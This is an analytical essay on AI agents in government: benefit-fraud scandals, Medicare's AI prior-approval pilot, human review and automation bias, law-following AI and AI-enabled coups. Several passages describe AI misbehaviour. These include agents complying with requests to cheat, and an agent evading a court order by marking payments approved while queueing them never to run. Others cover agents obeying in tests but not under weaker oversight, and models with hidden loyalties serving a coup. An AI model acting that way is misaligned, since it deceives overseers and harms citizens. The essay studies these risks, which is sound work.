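From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013, officials used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and for years the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each victim at least 30,000 euros and has since recognised more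 than 40,000 victims.

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, came closest to deciding alone. From October 2013 to August 2015 it looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, which it sometimes created itself by spreading earnings evenly over weeks in which people hadn't worked. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud and demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2018 that the system had made 40,195 fraud findings without human involvement, and that 85% were wrong. Officials took some part in another 22,589 cases, of which 44% were wrong. Michigan refunded about $21 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

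Each of these systems used fixed rules or a statistical score rather than an AI agent, so an investigator who understood the method could find the other people it had harmed. An agent may be less predictable, but it could also do better. An agent that read the student's payslips would notice that she had stopped working in June. But the Australian department used averaging because it didn't want to collect payslips itself, so an agent with the same instructions and data would have produced the same debts.

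Robodebt also shows a limit of accuracy tests. The software calculated correctly and would have passed a test of whether it followed its instructions, but those instructions were unlawful. An office that wants to use an agent therefore needs a lawyer to check what the agent will treat as proof, as well as an engineer to count its errors.

In Australia and Michigan, the office also put the burden of proof on the citizen and treated silence as an admission. This lesson applies directly to agents, because an agent could send letters with deadlines to 100,000 people in a night, some of whom will have moved house or be in hospital. A simple safeguard would be to forbid the agent to draw any conclusion from a missing reply. Michigan's figures also suggest that involving officials helped but was far from enough, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

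### What governments use now

Governments have mostly used AI to give information. The largest such service for which figures are available is South Korea's AI search on Government24, the country's main website for public services. People describe what they need in ordinary language, and the search directs them to the right procedure. According to the Korean daily 서울신문's *몰라서 못 받는 혜택 없게”…AI가 먼저 찾아 신청까지* (2026), a 71-year-old living alone can misspell the word for "benefit" and still get a list of suitable schemes. The service counted 55 million users in its first six months, more than the country's population, so the figure must include repeat visits. Of its recommendations, 62.4% led to an administrative procedure, and 85% of 5,897 people surveyed were satisfied.

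These figures don't show how often the answers were right. A user who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may be satisfied with the service and never apply. No office has refused her, so she has no decision to appeal. The government could measure accuracy by asking officials to check a random sample of conversations.

Britain announced a similar but narrower service in June. Dartford, in *Starmer to pledge no community is left behind in the 'tech revolution'*, reports a roughly three-month trial of an assistant that helps jobseekers with career advice and CVs.

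Some services now carry out simple transactions. Koreans can chat with an AI in the messaging app KakaoTalk to check their state pension record and get about 100 kinds of certificate, and voluntary enrolment in the pension scheme was due to follow, according to 김's *국민연금 가입내역, 카카오톡으로 확인…'AI 국민비서' 서비스 개시*. The government also planned to pilot automatic applications for 19 benefits, including grants for new parents, by the end of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s ‘AI for all’ launches Dec. 15* reported that a broader programme with agents linked to government systems was due to start on 15 December.

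Ukraine's assistant, Diia.AI, issues income and residency certificates and takes payments for traffic fines, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). By March it had more than 200,000 users and had issued over 6,000 certificates (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*), so most people had apparently used it for something else. Kazakhstan planned 50 agents by the end of 2026, and an official quoted by Astana Hub put the first one's accuracy at 75%. If that means one answer in four is wrong, the agent isn't ready to do more than help people find forms.

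These transactions mostly favour the applicant, and all of them have fixed rules, so nobody has to judge whether someone deserves a certificate. An error can still do harm, for example if an agent enrols someone in a pension scheme she can't afford.

Other systems help officials with their own work. South Korea's On-AI searches policies, summarises documents, and drafts reports and meeting minutes. Twenty-five central agencies were using it in October, and it was due to reach 47 by the end of the year. *보고서·회의록 등 ‘AI 동료’ 활용 … 공직사회 업무 방식 확 달라졌다* (강, 2026) describes an official who produced meeting minutes and a draft report in ten minutes, but also quotes a computer scientist saying there are still too few objective measures of whether the work has become more efficient. *Anthropic partners with California to expand AI use by government workers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California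 state agencies can buy Claude at half price for similar tasks.

An AI system that only assists an official can come close to deciding a claim itself. A Korean system for veterans' claims will check for missing documents, find similar cases and draft the review, while an official makes the final decision (김, in *보훈심사·치안 현장에 AI 도입…규제·조달·인사·감사까지 6개 분야 확대*). If the system finds five similar claims that failed but misses five that succeeded, the official may refuse a veteran's claim without knowing that approval was also an option.

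Agencies may not be organised to notice such problems. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials who work on AI. Their data protection and security teams typically reviewed a project when it started or changed in a way that concerned them, and supervision generally didn't continue after approval. Some officials described the relationship as adversarial and reduced the scope of their projects before involving these teams. The six officials came from one training course and can't represent the country's administration, but an agency that works this way would check an agent when it was introduced and might miss a model update three months later. *Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), whose members are officials facing the problem in their own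 countries, likewise warns that capabilities are developing faster than governments' arrangements for controlling them.

### Medicare's pilot with prior approval

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, has gone further and lets companies that use AI take part in refusals. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) began on 1 January 2026 in six states. Doctors are expected to ask for approval before their patients have any of more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. A different company handles the requests in each state. The companies use AI to compare requests with Medicare's rules, but little is known about their systems, which may not be agents. A qualified clinician must review every denial.

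The government had good reason to look at some of these services. Medicare's average spending on each skin substitute service (a treatment for wounds) rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by KFF, a health research organisation, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

The programme started badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for its records, and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages of them. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. EFF opposes the programme, but the records come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS),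 the agency that runs it. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters, released later, in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials.

Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and proposed to approve every request until it was. In principle, the government would then bear the cost of the unfinished software, and patients wouldn't have to wait. But the records that EFF obtained include complaints in March from medical providers that Innovaccer's slow responses had left patients in pain.

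A study compared treatment in the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the first six months after it. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The programme probably caused the fall, because services that didn't yet need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. One of the researchers, Hannah Neprash, said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the approval requirement itself, which might have discouraged doctors even if people had handled every request.

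The way the companies are paid makes the problem worse. They earn money when a denial saves Medicare a payment, but lose it if the patient wins on appeal. Low scores for speed and accuracy reduce their pay by only 5–10%. Suppose a company gets $100 for each denial that stands and makes 1,000 correct denials, which earns it $100,000. If it also makes 200 wrong denials and patients overturn ten of them, it earns $119,000, or $107,100 after a 10% penalty. A company paid this way profits from wrong denials unless many patients appeal.

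### Backlogs, consistency and the lack of choice

The best argument for agents in government is that waiting for a decision also harms people. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and decides 950. After a year, 2,600 people are waiting. If an agent that gathers documents but cannot refuse claims saves officials a tenth of their time on each file, they can decide about 1,055 claims a week and clear the backlog in less than a year.

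But AI doesn't always shorten waits. The University of Washington's medical system reported that standard approvals took three days before WISeR and 15 to 20 days under it, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. Cantwell is a critic of the programme, and the figure covers only one hospital system. Still, it illustrates how a new check can create more work than the technology saves.

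Agents might also treat people more consistently. Whether Grace gets her benefit shouldn't depend on which official opens her file. A single agent could apply the same reading of "safely" to everyone, and the department could publish that reading so claimants and their lawyers could dispute it. WISeR lacks this advantage because, according to an executive at one of the companies, each would run its own algorithm. A lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* feared that results could differ from state to state.

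Round-the-clock service is the least controversial benefit. A shift worker can ask about childcare support at midnight, and an agent can answer in her language. Constant availability matters most to people who can't easily reach an office, although some of them also struggle to use chatbots.

The main objection is that citizens can't go elsewhere. If a lender's agent misreads Leila's bank statement, another lender may read it correctly, but no other department can pay Grace's benefit if the agent misreads her form. A bad lender also loses customers, while a benefits office saves money when it wrongly refuses people. Claimants also can't meaningfully consent to the agent if refusing means going without an income.

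Grace can't choose her human official either, but that official's mistakes affect only one caseload, and the colleague who reconsiders her claim may see it differently. If the department used one agent for every claim, she would have nobody who might disagree with it unless the department made sure she did. Her lack of choice is therefore a reason to hold a government's agent to a higher standard than a lender's, but it doesn't rule out using one.

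A benefits department could let an agent approve clear cases and send all the others to an official. At worst, the department would pay some people who don't qualify. Suppose the agent approves 40,000 claims of £4,000 a year each, and 1% are wrong. The mistakes would cost £1.6 million a year, which the department could weigh against the time its officials save. But officials would see only doubtful claims and might begin to distrust every claimant.

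### How many errors appeals correct

Officials often defend automated decisions by pointing to the right of appeal. Suppose an office refuses 40,000 of 100,000 claims, 10% of the refusals (4,000) are wrong, and three-quarters of the wrongly refused people who appeal win.

| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | Appeals | Errors corrected | Errors that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40 | 30 | 3,970 |
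| 10% | 400 | 300 | 3,700 |
| 30% | 1,200 | 900 | 3,100 |
| 60% | 2,400 | 1,800 | 2,200 |

Even if most of the victims appeal, more than half of the errors remain. The 1% appeal rate in the top row is plausible. In 2018, the inspector general of the US health department found that patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of denials by private insurers that provide Medicare coverage. The insurers reversed 75% of the appealed denials. Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites this figure, and a 95% reversal rate for care after a hospital stay, as a sign that initial denials were often unfounded. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't conclude that 75% of all denials were wrong.

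The office can make the opposite mistake with its own figures. If 10% of the 4,000 people it wrongly refused appeal, and 5% of the 36,000 it correctly refused also appeal, it receives 2,200 appeals. It loses 300, or 14%. It could truthfully announce that fewer than 1% of its refusals had been overturned, although 10% were wrong. The office also can't learn from appeals about people who received money they weren't entitled to, because those people don't complain.

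Agents change this calculation in two ways. They could help claimants write appeals, so that more people challenge wrong refusals, though a tribunal that can hear 2,500 cases a year would soon fall behind if it received 6,000. An agent also tends to repeat its mistakes, so appeals against its decisions provide more information than appeals against the decisions of many different officials. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 wrong refusals have the same cause, such as reading "manages at home" as proof that someone can cook. If 10% of those people appeal, the tribunal will decide 100 cases that all depend on the same phrase, and 75 of the claimants will win. Someone who compared the rulings could find the fault, and the office could reopen the other 925 cases.

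Appeals can correct an office's wider errors only if the office applies the rulings to other cases and the judges don't share the error. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing, but kept sending the same demands to other people. In the Netherlands, parents went to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

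An office can learn more about its errors by checking its own decisions than by waiting for complaints. If experienced officials decided a random sample of 400 refusals again and found 40 wrong, the office would know that its error rate was probably between 7% and 13%. At two hours a file, this would take 800 hours, less than half a year of one person's work. The sample could include claimants who hadn't understood the refusal letter, had missed the deadline for appealing or hadn't wanted to face a tribunal. The review would correct only the 40 errors it found, so the office would also have to look for their causes and reopen similar cases.

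## Policy advice, rule-writing and unlawful orders

Civil servants also advise ministers, draft rules, weigh the public's responses to them and choose which businesses to inspect. This work can affect millions of people at once, and there is no list of correct answers to test an agent against. A tribunal can compare a decision on Grace's benefits claim with the regulations, but nobody can check a minister's briefing that way. The work also brings officials close to people in power, who sometimes ask for things the law forbids.

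### Work without an answer key

Suppose a transport minister asks an agent whether every coach should have a device that brakes when the driver falls asleep. Each year, the device would cost coach companies £60 million and prevent about 20 deaths. To weigh one against the other, someone has to put a price on preventing a death. The benefits come to £50 million if that price is £2.5 million, which makes the rule look wasteful, but £80 million if it is £4 million, which makes the rule look worthwhile. The agent could get every sum right and quote every study correctly, and the minister might still not realise that its recommendation depended on a price she could have set differently.

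If the government has a standard figure, a tester can check that the agent used it. But the briefing involves other choices, such as whether to mention that small rural companies would pay most of the cost, or that shorter driving hours might save as many lives. Two experienced officials could write quite different briefings, both good. A tester can check the facts, see whether the agent disclosed its assumptions, and rerun the analysis with different ones. Whether the advice was good may become clear only years later, if at all, because nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done.

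The same problem arises with inspections. Suppose a department can inspect 500 of 20,000 workplaces. If it asks an agent to find as many violations as possible, the agent may pick small cafés with untidy paperwork. If it asks the agent to prevent deaths, the agent may pick chemical plants, where inspectors find nothing on most visits. The café list would score higher on a test of how well the agent predicts violations. Both lists reflect a policy, but the minister may see only a ranking that software produced. And because inspectors find violations only where they look, next year's data will seem to confirm the choice.

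When a department leaves such choices open, the agent relies on tendencies it acquired in training, so its supplier influences policy, perhaps unintentionally. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that AI models' stated political views were closest to the centre left. It also describes how Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after Google tried to make its pictures of people more varied. If ten departments use one model, ministers will get ten briefings that lean the same way, and may take the agreement as confirmation. Officials could reduce this risk by writing down the main value choices before the agent starts work.

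### Drafting rules and reading consultations

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. It based the report on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration the previous month, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work. He typed in a topic and got something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. Another employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

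The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted staff to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, with Gemini's part taking no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. His impatience is understandable. According to Caputo, changing one number in a US air pollution standard recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

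An agent could reasonably take over some of that paperwork, but officials also discover what a rule would do by drafting it. Someone who writes the coach rule has to decide whether it covers a church's 16-seat minibus. If an agent writes the rule, it may settle that question without any official noticing.

The presenter expected staff to catch Gemini's errors, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers. Its former acting chief AI officer, Mike Horton, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Outside researchers told ProPublica that Gemini could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. But staff who relied on it too heavily might breach the legal requirement to base federal rules on reasoned decisions. It is unclear how far the plan has gone. Two administration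 officials doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it mostly marketing.

Governments also use AI to analyse public responses to proposals. In 2025, the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts responses into themes, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials. This is good evidence that the tool can sort responses, but not that a department relying on it will give each point the right weight.

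Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 responses to the coach proposal are copies of one campaign letter, and 12 come from drivers who have tried the device and say it brakes for shadows. A summary that ranked points by how often they were mentioned would put the drivers' complaint last, although theirs may be the only responses that should change the rule. Officials could ask the tool for rare but specific objections and read those themselves.

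Albania has gone furthest, at least in name, by calling an AI system a minister. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, previously an assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would keep public tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician still answers for it. The title is weak evidence that an AI system decides who wins a contract.

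### Serving the minister and obeying the law

Civil servants have to serve the elected government, even when they would have voted against its policies, and they have to obey the law. These duties rarely conflict. Britain has a formal procedure for some conflicts. If a minister's plan would be improper, unworkable or poor value for money, the department's most senior official must ask for a written direction before spending the money. The minister can insist, but the auditors then get a copy of the direction, which names the minister. O'Keefe and colleagues note that in the United States, soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear.

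Officials also restrain ministers in less formal ways. They can ask for legal advice, tell an auditor or a journalist, resign or simply work slowly. The more officials an order requires, the more chances there are for one of them to resist. Suppose a minister needs 50 officials to carry out tax investigations into his critics. If each has a 5% chance of objecting or leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If agents do most of the work and the minister needs only five officials, the chance falls to 23%. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence each other and frightened colleagues may all stay silent. Still, the example shows that this restraint could weaken long before agents replace every official.

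The restraint has drawbacks, because an official who delays a lawful policy he dislikes thwarts the voters. It is also unreliable. Australian officials knew of doubts about Robodebt's legality before it began, and the scheme still ran for years. And it depends on officials being able to object without losing their jobs. Caputo cites a US rule of February 2026 that created a class of career officials whom the government can dismiss at will.

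### Whether agents refuse improper instructions

An AI agent has no job to lose by objecting to an unlawful order, but it has no reason to object unless its developers have given it one. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human agents that reported die rolls for participants, who earned more money for higher numbers. When participants asked for outright cheating, the AI agents complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Telling the AI agents explicitly not to cheat at that task worked better than general appeals to ethics.

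Models also differ widely in how often they refuse harmful tasks. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 110 such tasks, such as ordering a fake passport. When the researchers didn't try to trick the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the tasks and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. A ministry's choice of supplier could therefore determine whether its agents refuse an improper order.

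Both experiments used models about two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Neither tested the case that matters most in a ministry, where someone entitled to give orders asks for something that sounds reasonable but is unlawful only because of a statute or a court ruling. A department could test for this with 200 realistic instructions, half of them lawful. It would need to count the lawful instructions the agent refused as well as the unlawful ones it obeyed, since an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

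### The proposal for law-following agents

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that serve their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They have in mind future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

O'Keefe and colleagues start from the powers that governments may give AI agents, such as deciding who gets benefits or starting legal proceedings. The threat of prison, a lawsuit or disgrace restrains human officials but not an agent that only does what its principal wants, and immunity rules often protect the government from lawsuits over what the agent does. But developers can shape an agent's behaviour, and testers can examine it before the agent starts work. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that governments should not use agents in the most sensitive roles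 until tests have shown that they reliably follow core laws, such as the constitution and criminal law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that agents must follow these laws even when told not to.

They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine as punishment, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only persons and the state itself may be immune. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 40 scholars. They disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human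 officials.

The proposal would also limit the influence of model developers, who are unelected but already train their models to refuse some requests on ethical grounds. Legislatures make the law in public, and courts settle disputes about what it means. Developers would still have some influence, because the way they train an agent would affect how it interprets an unclear law.

It is harder to say whose reading of the law the agent should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could predict how a court would rule. This might work for benefit payments, but many legal questions about the executive's powers never reach a court. A US president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to refuse to follow them. Judges might also gain too much power if a single ruling changed the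 behaviour of every agent in the country. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) questions whether developers can ensure that an agent keeps obeying the law, since it might obey in tests and behave differently once oversight weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably follow any set of constraints. Their proposal therefore depends on tests that can detect when an agent won't reliably obey the law, and a government would still need to limit what the agent can access.

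O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that such tests would slow down governments' use of AI. They hope to design requirements that avoid this, but have not yet done so. Governments could limit the delay by requiring the tests only for roles where a lawless agent could do serious harm, which would exempt, for example, an agent that books meeting rooms.

### A minister, a court order and 6,000 payments

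Suppose a court has ordered a benefits department not to suspend anyone's disability payments without first hearing from the claimant. On Friday evening, the minister learns that criminals have been changing claimants' bank details. He tells an agent to "hold" Monday's payment of £300 to each of the 6,000 people whose details changed this month. A hold probably counts as a suspension, but a lawyer could argue that it is only a short security check.

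If the agent obeys, 6,000 people will go without payments totalling £1.8 million, perhaps before any lawyer has seen the instruction. The court order may not help much. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a court can order a principal to restrain an agent, but an agent loyal only to its principal will still break the law if it can keep the principal out of trouble. For example, it might mark the payments as approved but put them in a queue that never runs.

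If the agent refuses, everyone gets paid, and £36,000 goes to criminals if 2% of the changes were fraudulent. The agent has protected the claimants better than a nervous junior official might have, provided it read the court order correctly. If it misread the order, software has blocked a lawful instruction from an elected minister.

The agent could instead keep the payments running and refer the question to a named lawyer in the department, with the instruction and the court order attached. The lawyer would have until Sunday to answer, and might propose a lawful alternative, such as contacting all 6,000 people and pausing payments only to those who say they never changed their details. If she approved the hold, her name would be on the decision, and the court could ask her to explain it.

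| Response | Who sets it | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey | The ministry, through the agent's instructions, if the supplier's training permits it | People lose income unlawfully before anyone objects |
| Refuse | The supplier, through training, or the legislature, by requiring law-following agents | The agent misreads the law and overrules an elected minister |
| Refer | The ministry, through instructions and permissions, or the legislature, by making referral compulsory | The named official approves whatever the minister wants |

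Referring the order to the lawyer seems best here, because its meaning is arguable and the lawyer can answer before the payments are due. If the order were plainly illegal, such as an instruction to stop paying people who had criticised the minister, the agent should refuse and report it instead.

Referral also works only if the lawyer has some independence, because her approval means little if the minister can dismiss her over the weekend. Many offices may have no suitable person. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials, and only one mentioned a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. A legislature could solve this by naming an official whom the minister can't remove. It would also have to stop the minister from rewriting the agent's instructions, for example by having the payment system reject any mass hold that the official hasn't approved.

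### Obedient agents and the seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, extends the worry about obedient agents to coups. It argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that these people can refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do all their work, that leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

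In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch. The systems must put his directives first and make only minimal checks that their actions are legal. Officials resign in protest, but he replaces them with more AI systems, and the courts let him continue. A government like this could monitor and censor its opponents, and its leader might gradually escape all control without using the army. The head of an AI company might also build a hidden loyalty to himself into models that a government later buys.

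Forethought says this would require AI far more capable than today's, better than the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning. People disagree about whether and when such systems will exist. Current agents still struggle to find facts in disorganized files and could not run a government for a would-be dictator. But the example of the 50 tax officials suggests that a leader might not need to automate the whole state and could start by replacing the people most likely to object.

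Forethought concedes a real risk that a leader powerful enough to fill the government with loyal agents could also remove any safeguards against them. But it argues that the leader could not remove some safeguards alone, such as terms of use that the supplier enforces by technical means, and that safeguards may keep a tempting opportunity from arising. Such terms, however, let a private company decide what an elected government may do. Forethought's other recommendations reduce that problem by having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers and having auditors search models for hidden loyalties.

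A government could also keep people in charge of the few steps that abuses of power almost always involve, such as opening an investigation into a named person, cutting off someone's income or sending in the police. Agents could still prepare the files. If the minister needed a different official to sign off on each investigation of one of his critics, 50 investigations would again give 50 people the chance to refuse.

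## What human reviewers and checking models catch

Most plans for using agents in lending, software and government include a person who approves or rejects what the agent proposes. The protection this person provides depends on how many of the agent's mistakes she notices and corrects. Suppose Marta reviews the agent's decisions at Leila's lender before they take effect. The agent proposes to refuse Leila a loan because it has counted the $450 she pays a friend every month as a debt payment, when it is her share of a childminder's wages.

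### What a reviewer needs

To catch and correct this mistake, Marta has to see the bank statement itself, because the agent's summary contains only the conclusion that Leila's debts are too high. She must know enough about lending to suspect that a regular payment to a friend isn't always a loan. She needs time to phone Leila and the authority to approve the mortgage afterwards. She also needs an incentive to disagree. If her manager counts how many files she finishes, and she has to write a justification only when she overrules the agent, she will find it easier to agree.

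A reviewer is most useful when she has information that the machine doesn't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a study in which some judges did better than an algorithm. Facts from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, helped to predict the decisions of these judges but not of those who did worse. The better judges had probably used information that the algorithm lacked.

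The EU's AI Act covers some of Marta's needs. *Article 14* sets out what the developer of a high-risk system must make possible, and *Article 26* sets out what the organisation using it must do.

| What Marta needs | Developer's duty (Article 14) | Lender's duty (Article 26) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Enable her to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | No explicit duty |
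| Competence | No explicit duty | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Time | No explicit duty | Perhaps part of the "necessary support" she must get |
| Authority | Enable her to override or stop the system | Give her the necessary authority |
| A reason to disagree | Enable her to remain aware of automation bias | No explicit duty |

The act therefore contains little about time and nothing about targets or pay. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For loans, it doesn't specify how many people must check a decision or whether someone must check every decision.

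Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the act names. They criticise the act for giving the developer the duty to make reviewers aware of this bias, when the lender's own organisation can cause it too. A developer can't do much about a lender's target of 20 files an hour. The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that Marta relied too much on the agent, a regulator would have to know what she should have decided, and for many files nobody knows that.

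### A hundred hours of review a day

Suppose the agent decides 1,000 files a day and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. Spending six minutes on each file would take reviewers 100 hours a day, or about 17 people reading for six hours each. If they catch half the errors, 10 still pass each day.

In six minutes, Marta might check Leila's income and debts, but she wouldn't have time to phone Leila as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced staff took just under five minutes to check only the income in a food benefit case.

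The lender could save money by halving the time, but the reviewers would probably catch fewer errors. The catch rates below are assumptions.

| Minutes per file | Hours a day | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 200 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 100 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 30% | 6 | 14 |

At $40 an hour, each error caught costs $400 with six-minute reviews and about $333 with three-minute reviews. But with the shorter reviews, four more people get a wrong decision every day. Catching those four errors would cost the lender $500 each, which may well be less than a wrongful refusal costs the applicant.

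Reviewers can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. If they overrule the agent in 1% of the 980 correct files, they create about ten new errors, as many as they correct when they spend six minutes on each file. The lender would then be paying for 100 hours of review a day without reducing the number of errors. A lender that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch would not notice this.

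### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Engineers automate a job because people do it unreliably, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people who seldom do the job get out of practice, and the cases the machine can't handle are often the hardest.

A better agent can make this worse. If Marta reads 60 files a day and the agent gets 2% wrong, she meets about one error a day. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, she meets one about every eight working days. She gets less practice at recognising errors and has more reason to assume the next file is fine. The lender still benefits from the new model, because far fewer files are wrong, but it should expect Marta to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

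Marta can make several other mistakes when she reviews Leila's file. If she reads the agent's conclusion first, she may start from it, look for debts in the bank statement and take the $450 for one. Psychologists call this anchoring. If Leila's letter about the childminder is in the file and Marta still accepts the refusal, she is showing automation bias. If it is her fiftieth file of the day, she may approve the agent's decision without really reading the file, which people who work with agents call approval fatigue.

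Reviewers also have to do more work to disagree with an AI system than to agree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when they had a favourable view of AI, and when correcting them took extra work. Marta's lender could cheaply reduce the second problem by making it as quick to query a decision as to approve it.

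The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. Still, the doctors were experienced and the drop appeared within months, so a lender should not assume that its underwriters' skills will last without upkeep.

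### How often people follow bad advice

The strength of automation bias depends on who is reviewing and what they have at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers paid per task, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that didn't find it used experts on tasks from their own field. A few studies with experts on realistic tasks also found automation bias, but much less of it.

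*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found differences between groups when it compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of the cadets' answers followed the AI, compared with 18.2% of the public's. The comparison adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. Training or selection may explain the gap.

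The most relevant experiment for lenders is in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay, or done timed sums. Some of the staff decided alone. Others got advice from an AI system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from one that ignored both traits.

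Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the staff chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. The discriminatory system still led them to favour men, whereas they had favoured women without AI. They followed it as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

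It is therefore doubtful that the awareness Article 14 requires is enough. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The European Commission (2025), whose researchers ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The systems were simple statistical models and the stakes were a few euros, so a real underwriter might be more careful.

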